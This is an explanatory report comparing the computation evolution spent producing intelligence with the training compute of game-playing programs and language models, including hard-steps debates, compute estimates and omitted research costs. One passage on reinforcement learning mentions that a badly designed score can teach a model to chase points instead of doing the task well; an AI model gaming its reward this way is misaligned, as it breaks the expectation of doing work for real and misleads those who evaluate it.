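The timing limits how many hard steps there were but not how hard they were. A step that takes a trillion years on average would leave the same record as one that takes ten billion. So even if we knew the number of hard steps, we could not work out how many planets a blind search would need. Shulman and Bostrom add that some bad luck does not show up in the timing. For example, nervous systems might evolve quickly everywhere, but most might be of a kind that can never support human-level intelligence and that crowds out any better design. Successful planets would then be rare,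 yet evolution on them would not look rushed.

### Intelligence in octopuses and crows

Observers must find that everything their intelligence required evolved at least once among their ancestors, but it need not have evolved more than once or in animals that are not their ancestors. Evidence from convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same ability, is therefore not distorted by this selection effect in the same way.

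The most striking case is the octopus, whose last common ancestor with humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses went on to evolve large central nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows split from the human line about 300 million years ago, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which split off about 100 million years ago, also use tools and may be about as intelligent as the great apes.

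This evidence covers much of the same period as Cotra's total. Getting from a worm's nervous system to a crow's probably didn't take extraordinary luck, since evolution did something similar several times on one planet. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence moderately supports the argument from evolution, even under self-sampling.

But the luck could have come earlier. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom count the nervous system among the features that evolved only once. The ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made large brains possible later. Eyes, for instance, evolved many times, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.

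Evolution may also have needed luck later, to get from a crow's abilities to a person's. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, and the way a crow or an octopus thinks may not scale up, just as a chess program cannot be extended into a general intelligence. But the lack of a second example is weak evidence of such luck, because the first species to reach this level may usually prevent a second. Humans have taken over the niche of dominant tool user and driven many species to extinction.

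### The dispute over whether there were hard steps

The case for hard steps relies on events that seem to have happened only once and on how late humans appeared. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) offers other explanations for both. It examines the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*.

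An event may look unique only because the other examples died out. The ancestors of plants and algae acquired their photosynthetic structures from bacteria over a billion years ago, and an amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same independently about 100 million years ago. Biologists long thought the first event was the only one, until they found out about *Paulinella*. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out in the distant past, nobody would know about them. An event may also look unique because its first occurrence prevented later ones, by filling the available niche or changing the planet. Photosynthesis, for example, added oxygen to the air and so destroyed the conditions in which life began.

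Mills and colleagues explain the late arrival of humans by the slow rise of oxygen. People need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the air has reliably contained that much for only about 400 million years, the last 9% of Earth's history. On this account, humans could not have appeared much earlier, however easy intelligence is to evolve. This removes Carter's main reason for adopting the hard-steps model, which was that nothing obvious could have delayed intelligence, though Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the model.

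Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends a modified version of the model. He accepts that the planet imposed long delays and models them as periods when the next step cannot happen. In the original model, humans arriving 80% of the way through the habitable period suggests four hard steps. With 1.5 billion years of delays, the best fit is two or three. One is the emergence of humans, and Watson's candidates for the others are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the complex cell.

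The step to humans matters most for estimating how much computation it takes to evolve a brain. Watson counts this step as hard because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years. The oxygen record does not settle the question, since it leaves about 400 million years in which such a species could have appeared. Mills and colleagues respond to the general point by questioning how unusual humans are. Nearly every ability behind human technology exists in some form in other animals, and other human-like species may have had comparable intelligence before they died out. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that the step to humans was hard.

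Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, take the opposite view from Mills and colleagues and propose that two transitions were especially difficult, the genetic code and symbolic language. In each, a code is useless without an interpreter, which itself depends on the code, so the two have to develop together. Convergent evolution leaves open how hard it was to get from crow-like to human intelligence, and the difficulty of developing language would fall in that gap. However, the argument is a conjecture supported by game theory, and it gives no probability from which to calculate a number of planets.

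Astronomers may eventually be able to test part of this. If there were no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Watson expects them to be so rare that nobody will find one. Either result would be better evidence about photosynthesis than about brains.

### How much luck could add to the total

Erdil has tried to put a number on the correction for luck, which Ahuja and Schmidt report as anything from zero to six orders of magnitude. His starting point is a model by Hanson in which, in the middle scenario, one planet in 10^20 produces a civilisation that spreads through space. Multiplying 10^41 FLOP by 10^20 planets would give 10^61. But an engineer whose simulated planet had not yet produced intelligence could keep it running instead of starting again. With six hard steps, which is Hanson's estimate, doubling the time multiplies the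 chance of success by 2^6, or 64. Raising a chance of 10^−20 to near certainty then takes only about 2,000 times as long:

10^(20/6) ≈ 2,000

That would bring the total to about 2×10^44 FLOP. Hanson considers anything from 3 to 12 steps plausible, which would multiply the time by about 5 million or by about 50.

This reduction depends on the steps being similarly difficult. If one step accounts for nearly all the improbability, running the planet for longer helps much less, and the factor returns to about 10^20. The timing of evolution doesn't rule this out. But several of the steps most likely to have been hard came before nervous systems, and engineers can skip those because they already have computers and don't need to evolve cells or photosynthesis.

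Erdil also argues for making no correction at all. If everything that matters for general intelligence evolved in the last 10 million years, and hard steps are typically hundreds of millions of years apart, then the last hard step was probably over before that period began. But while this spacing makes it unlikely that two hard steps occurred within the period, it is much weaker evidence against a single one. Carter's original list of hard steps had only two entries, and one was a final breakthrough in the development of the human brain.

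## Training compute of game-playing and language models

A company can work out a model's training compute from the chips it used and how long they ran. Most companies keep the figure secret, so outsiders have to estimate it, usually to within a factor of a few. Evolution's total is far less certain. Reasonable assumptions put it anywhere from 3×10^39 FLOP to more than 10^44 FLOP.

### How outsiders estimate a training run

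The most reliable method needs only the size of the network and the amount of data. In a simple network, Cotra notes, each parameter performs about one multiplication and one addition every time the network runs. A language model runs once for each token of text, which is a word or a piece of a word. Adding the backward pass triples the arithmetic, to about 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

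Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens of text, according to Meta. At about six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI gives the same figure in its list of large models and labels it "high-precision". Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those count in the calculation. If a company keeps a model's design secret, outsiders have to guess that number.

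When nobody outside the company knows the parameters or the data, the hardware can take their place. An example in *my picture of the present in ai*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, starts with 300 megawatts of electricity, enough for about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip performs at most 2×10^15 FLOP/s, or 4×10^20 FLOP/s for all of them. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the example assumes that they achieve 40% of their top speed over three months, which is about 8×10^6 seconds:

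4×10^20 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8×10^6 seconds = 1.3×10^27 FLOP

If the company reveals nothing, the number of chips, the months of training and the 40% are all guesses. The result also depends on the number format. An H100 can perform twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit numbers, so a company that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit can double its FLOP without more chips or training time.

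Epoch AI uses a third method for models whose developers disclose almost nothing, estimating their training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve to models with known compute and reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. It then takes the median across all the benchmarks. Epoch AI checked the method by hiding the known compute figures one at a time and estimating them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, which used 1.0×10^24 FLOP, the method gave 4.6×10^24.

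Test scores are a misleading guide to training compute when training methods improve, because a small, well-trained recent model can score as well as a large older one. Epoch AI does not estimate compute from test scores for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering and so score higher for the same training compute. Sometimes the only evidence is what a model cost. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which let Epoch AI narrow its training compute only to between 1.1×10^25 and 1.0×10^26 FLOP.

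An error of that size hardly affects a gap of fourteen orders of magnitude, though it matters a great deal when comparing two companies.

### Game-playing programs from 2017 to 2019

Before language models took over, the largest training runs taught programs to play games. The four best known used between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

| Program | Game | What it learned from | Main result | Training FLOP |
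|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind, 2017) | Go | Games against itself | Won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 | 3×10^23 |
| AlphaZero (DeepMind, 2017) | Chess, shogi and Go | Games against itself | Beat Stockfish and Elmo, leading programs for chess and shogi | 4×10^22 |
| OpenAI Five (OpenAI, 2019) | Dota 2, a team battle game | Games against itself and its older versions | Beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0 | 7×10^22 |
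| AlphaStar (DeepMind, 2019) | StarCraft II, a war game | Nearly a million recorded human games, then games against other versions of itself | Ranked above 99.8% of active players | 10^23 |

The AlphaGo Zero figure follows from details that DeepMind published. The program played 29 million games against itself. Before each move it looked ahead at 1,600 positions, and it judged each one by running its network, which took about 3.4×10^10 FLOP. At roughly 200 moves a game, the total is:

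29 million × 200 × 1,600 × 3.4×10^10 FLOP ≈ 3×10^23 FLOP

Adjusting the parameters took less than 1% of this compute. Nearly all the rest went into playing, much as scoring takes most of the computing in an evolutionary search. The look-ahead also gave the network something better to learn from than wins and losses. A search of 1,600 positions usually finds a better move than the network would pick without searching, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the move the search would select. The improved network then made the next search stronger.

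OpenAI reported that training OpenAI Five took 770 petaflop/s-days of compute. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 FLOP/s sustained for a day, or 8.6×10^19 FLOP, so the total is about 7×10^22 FLOP. The program started from random play, but its designers gave it small rewards during the game, such as for collecting gold, because it is hard to tell from a win at the end of a 45-minute game which of thousands of actions helped. It also played a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

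AlphaStar had the most human help. It became a competent player by imitating recorded human games before it began to learn from wins and losses. StarCraft II hides most of the map and requires decisions on several timescales at once. Cotra expects programs trained on such games to be much more impressive at fast, precise reflexes than at strategy, because they practise reflexes constantly but strategy only once a game. AlphaStar's ranking above 99.8% of players therefore doesn't show that it had a better grasp of strategy than they did.

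### AlphaStar against the first animals

At Cotra's rate of 10^25 FLOP/s for all living animals, AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP of training compute equals a hundredth of a second of evolution. Spreading her total of 10^41 FLOP over a billion years gives a lower rate of 3×10^24 FLOP/s, which makes AlphaStar's training equal to a thirtieth of a second. Yet AlphaStar could manage an economy and an army against a skilled human opponent, while the first animals with neurons could do little more than move and feed, even after millions of years of selection.

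Expressing AlphaStar's compute as a hundredth of a second of evolution is misleading, because no worm reproduces in that time and so no selection takes place. The same 10^23 FLOP would cover many generations of a smaller population. A *C. elegans* worm takes about three and a half days to produce the next generation, during which its nervous system performs 3×10^9 FLOP at Cotra's rate. AlphaStar's compute would therefore cover a million worms for 30 million generations, or about 300,000 years of breeding. It seems very unlikely that the worms would evolve the ability to play StarCraft, even if somebody chose the parents of each generation for that purpose. Nobody has run this experiment, but it would be a much fairer comparison than a hundredth of a second.

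The choice of task also favours AlphaStar, because natural selection did not select animals for their ability to play StarCraft. A worm cannot play the game, but it can find food in soil, avoid predators and reproduce, none of which AlphaStar can do. The comparison would be fair only if evolution and training had both optimised for the same ability.

Games also supply much of what an animal has to work out for itself. AlphaZero's look-ahead used a perfect copy of the rules, so the program could compute exactly what position a move would lead to. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, instead learned to predict the consequences of its moves, and it matched AlphaZero without having the rules to search with. But it still received an unambiguous score at the end of each game, and it could play millions of games without injury. These systems are therefore good evidence that gradient-based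 training can reach a superhuman level from little more than a score, with under 10^24 FLOP, but poor evidence about the computation needed for general intelligence, because each trained network could do only one thing.

A game-playing model can be less reliable at its one game than its results suggest. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any person. The opponent lost to human amateurs, but it had found positions that KataGo misjudged. A strong amateur player learned the strategy and beat KataGo too.

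In 2026 specialised programs remain far better than people at chess, Go and shogi, but the largest training runs no longer produce game-playing programs. When Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, it found no publicly disclosed game-playing programs. Games now serve more as tests for general models. In May 2025 Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the role-playing game *Pokémon Blue*, with the help of software that described the screen and kept track of the map. It took hundreds of hours, many times longer than a child would need. Gemini had not been trained specifically to play the game, unlike AlphaStar, which was trained to play *StarCraft II*.

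### Language models from GPT-1 to GPT-6 Astra

The best public series of estimates for language models comes from an October 2026 New York Times article, cited here in its Italian version, *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026). It covers five OpenAI models. GPT-1 (2018) took 1.8×10^19 FLOP to train, GPT-2 (2019) took 5×10^21, GPT-3.5 (2022) took 2.6×10^24, and GPT-4 (2023) took 2.1×10^25. GPT-6 Astra (2026) took nearly 10^27, more than 50 million times as much as GPT-1.

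GPT-1 used about five thousand times less compute than AlphaStar, and GPT-6 Astra used nearly ten thousand times more. OpenAI does not publish its training compute, so all the recent figures are estimates. The GPT-4 figure matches Epoch AI's estimate, which is based on the hardware and the length of the training run. Epoch AI labels that estimate "low-precision".

The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is almost twice Epoch AI's figure of 5×10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, previously the largest known training run. Both round to 10^27 FLOP, so the gap with evolution's computation is a factor of 10^14 for either model.

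Anthropic surprised many people on 4 December 2026 when its co-founder Sam McCandlish stated that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them much less (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). They included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. The FLOP figure covers the later stages of training as well as the initial training on text, according to backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

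The word "most" in the statement allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from prices and hardware, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with larger training runs for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's biggest models. He had earlier estimated that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3×10^26 FLOP. After the announcement he thought about a quarter of that was more likely, which suggests that even an experienced outsider's estimate can be off by a factor of four. He changed his estimate partly because Anthropic may have trained the models with 16-bit numbers, while he had assumed 8-bit ones.

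### What the compute has bought

Bhatia had three of the OpenAI models continue the words "Albert Einstein is known for". GPT-1 wrote a few words about his genius and then drifted into a phone call between "albert" and a woman called Veronica. GPT-2 stayed on the subject and sounded like an encyclopedia, but it wrongly said he was born in Berlin and studied in Vienna. GPT-3.5 gave a short and mostly correct summary of his work on relativity and his Nobel Prize. The models got their facts about Einstein from the human-written text OpenAI trained them on, not from programmers.

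Language models now write software and prove theorems, and researchers compare them by combining the results of many tests into one score. Epoch AI's capabilities index covers mathematics, programming, general knowledge and conceptual reasoning. Anthropic keeps its own version, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's December disclosures, lists the scores. GPT-4o, from 2024, scores 127. The strongest released Claude model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4, and a model that Anthropic was using only internally in November 2026 scores 186.3. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 the same month, though Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal settings and OpenAI's in the settings available to the public.

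An index of this kind ranks models, but it has no zero point and no level that marks human ability. The evaluation group METR uses a more concrete measure, the time a skilled person needs for the longest tasks that a model can usually complete. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on how Cotra's forecast turned out, says that the best models have progressed from tasks that take people seconds to tasks that take hours, and are about to reach tasks that take a full day. Models have improved further since the essay was published.

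People also still have an advantage on long tasks. Someone can run a project for months, notice that the original plan was wrong and change it. In 2020, Cotra expected language models to be weaker here, predicting that they would make more errors of consistency than of grammar in a long story, because they get far more practice with short stretches of text during training. People also learn new skills from far less experience, and they have bodies. Much of the computation in Cotra's total went into controlling muscles and interpreting what an animal saw or touched, and none of the language models discussed here were trained to control a body.

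Capability does not follow training compute closely either. After learning to predict text, a model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score, much as AlphaStar improved after imitating people. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has thousands of scored environments for this, and that a badly designed score in even one of them can teach a model to chase points instead of doing the task well.

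OpenAI's models show how much this stage can add. GPT-4o and o1 predict text almost equally well, and o3 only slightly better, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 predicts text clearly better than o3 but scores only 137. Readers cannot tell from a single FLOP figure whether a training run produced a better text predictor or a better problem-solver.

### The compute gap for each system

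The next table divides three evolutionary totals by the training compute of each system. The central total is Cotra's 10^41 FLOP. The low total, 3×10^39, is hers assuming one FLOP/s per neuron. The high total, 3×10^44, is Shulman and Bostrom's with simple neurons.

| System | Training FLOP | Gap, low total | Gap, central total | Gap, high total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 1.8×10^19 | 2×10^20 | 6×10^21 | 2×10^25 |
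| GPT-2 | 5×10^21 | 6×10^17 | 2×10^19 | 6×10^22 |
| AlphaZero | 4×10^22 | 8×10^16 | 3×10^18 | 8×10^21 |
| OpenAI Five | 7×10^22 | 4×10^16 | 10^18 | 4×10^21 |
| AlphaStar | 10^23 | 3×10^16 | 10^18 | 3×10^21 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 3×10^23 | 10^16 | 3×10^17 | 10^21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.6×10^24 | 10^15 | 4×10^16 | 10^20 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1×10^25 | 10^14 | 5×10^15 | 10^19 |
| A Claude model at 10^26 | 10^26 | 3×10^13 | 10^15 | 3×10^18 |
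| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | 6×10^12 | 2×10^14 | 6×10^17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | nearly 10^27 | 3×10^12 | 10^14 | 3×10^17 |

Each gap varies by five orders of magnitude depending on the evolutionary total used, but by at most one because of uncertainty about training compute. Research on neurons would therefore improve the estimates more than complete disclosure from every AI company, which would hardly change them. Astral Codex Ten incorrectly gives Cotra's evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which would make GPT-6 Astra's gap 10^18.

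A large gap is impressive only if the system is also capable, so the gap has to be read alongside a description of what the system can do. GPT-1 has the largest gap in the table because OpenAI used so little compute to train it, and it is the least capable of the language models. An untrained network would have an infinite gap. The most capable systems in the table have the smallest gaps.

### Larger runs and better algorithms

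Companies keep using more compute in their largest training runs, which narrows the gap between those runs and evolution's computation. Researchers also keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less compute, so the gap for models at that level widens.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four- to sixfold. This growth narrows the gap between training compute and Cotra's total for evolution by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. If it continued, a training run would match her total in about 20 years.

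Training compute almost certainly can't keep growing until it reaches 10^41 FLOP. The hardware in the LessWrong example performs about 5×10^11 FLOP per joule at 40% of its top speed, so a run of that size would need 2×10^29 joules, or nearly 50,000 years of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Chips will become more efficient, but even at the human brain's efficiency the run would need about 500 years of sunlight, and training runs last months.

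Growth in training compute appears to have slowed already. GPT-6 Astra used about 43 times as much compute as GPT-4 did three years earlier, or about 3.5 times more each year. The supply of chips is growing even more slowly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Single training runs can outgrow the supply of chips for a while by taking a larger share of it, but not indefinitely. Money is less of an obstacle so far. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, though this pays for research and serving customers as well as training.

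The clearest measurement of better algorithms comes from image recognition. In 2012 a network called AlexNet set a new standard in classifying photographs. In a study described by Astral Codex Ten, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained later networks, stopping when they matched AlexNet. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. The gap between evolution's computation and the computation needed to reach AlexNet's level of ability had therefore widened by the same factor, because of better algorithms.

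Cotra based her forecast of algorithmic progress mainly on that study. She reduced the rate somewhat, because a narrow and well-defined test is easier to improve on than general ability. Progress on frontier models was instead faster than on the narrow test. Compute became about three times as effective each year, while she had expected an improvement of roughly 30%. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that AlexNet's task was an older problem, so researchers had already found most of the easy improvements, while plenty remained for frontier models. Her estimate of algorithmic progress did more than any other input to make her forecast too late.

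If that rate also applies to GPT-4's level of ability, matching GPT-4 in 2026 would take 27 times less compute than in 2023, or about 8×10^23 FLOP. The gap for that level would have grown from 5×10^15 to about 10^17 over those three years, while the gap for the largest run shrank to 10^14. Today's gap therefore probably understates how far the compute needed for a given ability falls below evolution's, because nobody has yet found the most compute-efficient way to train a model like GPT-6 Astra.

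On Astral Codex Ten's figures, training compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year and algorithms contributed a further factor of 3.0, which together made training 10.7 times as effective each year. With better algorithms, models can improve even if their training compute stays the same. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks a company could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, provided it keeps enough computing power for experiments. McCandlish expects even faster progress as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms.

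OpenAI and Anthropic have both published records of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI's chief scientist released its record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) replied with Anthropic's record, in which the loss stayed at 0.279 from mid-2024 to early 2025, then dropped to 0.250 by April 2026 and 0.225 by November. The two companies test on different texts, so only the trends are comparable.

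A falling loss can come from more compute or from better algorithms, and the loss curves alone do not show how much each contributed. Anthropic's statement about 10^26 FLOP suggests that algorithms, including better choice of data, account for much of its own drop in loss. OpenAI's run is estimated at nearly 10^27 FLOP, so compute could explain more of its drop. According to 机器之心's summary, METR's analysis found no matching acceleration in OpenAI's scores on the capabilities index. A sevenfold faster fall in loss therefore does not mean that the compute needed for a fixed level of ability is now falling seven times faster, and the older estimate of a factor of three a year remains the better guide.

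## Costs the training figure leaves out

GPT-6 Astra's training compute of nearly 10^27 FLOP covers one successful run. Cotra's 10^41 covers every animal since the first neurons, including those that died young or belonged to lineages that went extinct. A fair total for an AI model should therefore include the failures along the way, and arguably also the thinking of the people who designed the model and wrote its training text. Even a very generous allowance for all this closes only eight of the gap's fourteen orders of magnitude. But adding the computation it took to evolve those people's brains closes the gap entirely.

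### Experiments and failed runs

Before a company trains a model for release, it tests ideas on smaller models, generates artificial training data and trains some models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share of three companies' research compute spending that went to the final runs of released models. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. At two smaller Chinese companies, over one-year periods ending in 2025, it was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. Total spending on research compute was therefore about ten times the cost of the final runs at OpenAI, four times at MiniMax and eight times at Z.ai.

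The OpenAI share is a rough estimate. Epoch AI took the company's spending on research compute, about $5 billion, from press reports on documents shown to investors, and had to guess how much research spending OpenAI had spread over later years. It estimated the cost of the final runs separately. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. Multiplying the low ends of those ranges gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives $1.2 billion.

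Spending is also an imperfect measure of FLOP. Chips used for experiments spend more time idle, between runs or while someone looks for a bug, so a dollar of research buys fewer operations than a dollar of final training. OpenAI's factor of ten is therefore probably somewhat too high as a ratio of FLOP.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has published figures for compute itself. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, 2026) found that development took 82.2% of the compute behind Olmo 3, a family of language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, so the total was 5.6 times the compute of the final runs. Development here includes failed runs and ablations, which are runs that leave out one ingredient to see whether it matters. For a series of earlier models, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) put the environmental impact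 of development at only about half that of training, which would make the total impact about 1.5 times that of the final runs. Morrison expects the compute used for development to keep growing as companies add more stages of training after the initial one on text.

Failed runs may account for less of the omitted compute than their number suggests. During development of the speech model Moshi, 13% of the runs used nearly 90% of the compute, according to *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026). Failed runs were ten times as common as ablations, but each used less compute, presumably because researchers stop a run once it has clearly gone wrong.

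The size of a company's whole stock of chips provides a check on these ratios. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips, and that research and training took about half of its compute that year. At 40% of an H100's top 8-bit speed, the standard that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses to compare chips, half of OpenAI's chips would perform in a year:

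870,000 × 2×10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 3×10^7 seconds = 2×10^28 FLOP

That is about 20 times GPT-6 Astra's training compute, and OpenAI planned to spend three times as much on computing in 2026 as in 2025. Including a year of OpenAI's research therefore raises the training figure by between one and two orders of magnitude. Attributing all of that research to one model overstates its share, since the research also contributed to other models.

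Anthropic also spends more on compute for research than for serving customers. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on running models for users. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 again went to research. Customers use a model after it is finished, so the compute that serves them doesn't belong in the cost of producing it.

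One company's research compute still excludes the compute behind earlier generations of models and everything learned from other laboratories. Nobody has added up that total, but the supply of chips limits it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and expects the world's AI computing capacity to roughly triple in 2026. If every one of those chips ran at top speed from the day of its sale to the end of 2026, they would perform about 3×10^30 FLOP. AI research used far less, because much of that capacity went to choosing advertisements, making videos and answering users' questions. Even if all of it were counted toward GPT-6 Astra, the total would still be smaller than evolution's computation by a factor of 3×10^10.

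### The designers' thinking

Engineers chose GPT-6 Astra's design, its data and its training method, and their brains also performed computation. At 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, the cost is:

people × years × 3×10^7 seconds per year × 10^15 FLOP/s

A person's brain performs about 3×10^22 FLOP in a year, slightly less than DeepMind used to train AlphaZero. This is an overestimate of the computation a designer does at work, because it includes nights and holidays.

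Suppose 5,000 people worked on a model for two years. Their brains would have performed 3×10^26 FLOP, about a third of GPT-6 Astra's training compute. For the field as a whole, suppose a million people had each spent 50 years on computer science, chip design and AI. Their brains would have performed 1.6×10^30 FLOP, about half the limit for all AI chips. These headcounts are only illustrations, but even with a hundred times as many people, evolution's computation would still be more than 10^8 times larger.

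An hour of thought can save much more computation than it takes. An idea that cuts the compute needed for a 10^27 FLOP run by two-thirds saves nearly 7×10^26 FLOP, about as much as 20,000 brains perform in a year. So the designers' thinking adds little to the total, although training without their ideas might need vastly more compute.

AI models now do some of the designers' work, so that part is already counted as compute. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's own estimate of how much of its research Claude directs. The FLOP Claude uses for this are already in the total for Anthropic's chips, so adding them as human thinking would count them twice.

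### The people who wrote the text

Most people whose writing is used to train language models wrote it for other purposes and were not paid for that use. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates what it would cost to hire people to write the same amount of text. Even with minimum wages and the shortest feasible writing time, the estimate is 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training.

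Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words. Writing that much at 1,000 words an hour would take 12 billion hours, during which the writers' brains would perform 4×10^28 FLOP, about a thousand times what Meta used to train the model. This estimate counts only the time spent writing, but a good page on medicine or law also depends on years of study and on the work of earlier writers.

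It is hard to say where that chain of influence ends, so the safest ceiling counts every thought that anyone has ever had. Demographers estimate that about 1.2×10^11 people have ever been born. Allowing each of them 10^24 FLOP, or about 32 years at 10^15 FLOP/s, gives:

1.2×10^11 people × 10^24 FLOP ≈ 10^35 FLOP

This ceiling is a rough calculation made for this report. Its average of 32 years is probably too high, because for most of history a large share of children died young. It also includes people who lived before writing existed and the computation brains do while dreaming. Even so, it is only about a millionth of Cotra's total for evolution.

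| Item | FLOP | 10^41 divided by this item |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra's final training | nearly 10^27 | 10^14 |
| A year of OpenAI's research compute | 2×10^28 | 5×10^12 |
| Writing Llama 3.1's training text | 4×10^28 | 2×10^12 |
| A million people working for 50 years | 1.6×10^30 | 6×10^10 |
| All AI chips at top speed until the end of 2026 | 3×10^30 | 3×10^10 |
| All human thought | 10^35 | 10^6 |

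The last row depends on the estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, which could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. But Cotra assumes about the same amount of arithmetic per synapse for worms. If human synapses do a hundred times more arithmetic than Carlsmith supposes, worm synapses probably do too, and both totals rise together. The ratio of a million is therefore more reliable than either total.

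### Total cost and added cost

It is arbitrary to count human thought but not the evolutionary search that produced human brains. Nobody could have designed a network or written an encyclopedia without an evolved brain, and the 10^41 figure is meant to measure that search. A language model trained on human writing learns how people divide the world into objects, explain events and guess at one another's motives. Some of these habits come from natural selection, so a model that learns them by imitation benefits from evolution's search without repeating it.

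Including evolution's 10^41 FLOP would give every AI model almost the same total, because adding 10^27 FLOP of training changes it by only one part in a hundred trillion. GPT-1 and GPT-6 Astra would both have totals about equal to evolution's, and so would a model trained with a method a million times more or less efficient. The ratio of a model's total to evolution's would be about one in every case, so it couldn't be used to compare search methods.

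The same accounting problem arises on a smaller scale among AI companies. Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Denain and Wu note that this is consistent with MiniMax using an unusually large share of its research compute for final runs, since a company that can learn from a leading model needs fewer experiments. If MiniMax trained on those exchanges, its models depend partly on computation that Anthropic paid for. That computation belongs in an estimate of the compute needed to build such a model from nothing, but not in an estimate of the compute MiniMax needed given that Claude already existed.

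Economists separate the total cost of making something from the added cost of making one more. The same distinction applies to intelligent systems:

| | A person | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost, starting from the first neurons | 10^41 FLOP | 10^41 FLOP, plus at most 10^35 for human thought and nearly 10^27 for training |
| Added cost, given everything that already exists | about 10^24 FLOP | nearly 10^27 FLOP |

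The compute gap of 10^14 divides a person's total cost by an AI model's added cost. If both figures are totals, there is no gap. If both are added costs, the AI model takes roughly a thousand times more computation than the person, and the gap points the other way. (The added cost of a second copy of GPT-6 Astra is close to zero, because a computer can duplicate the parameters.)

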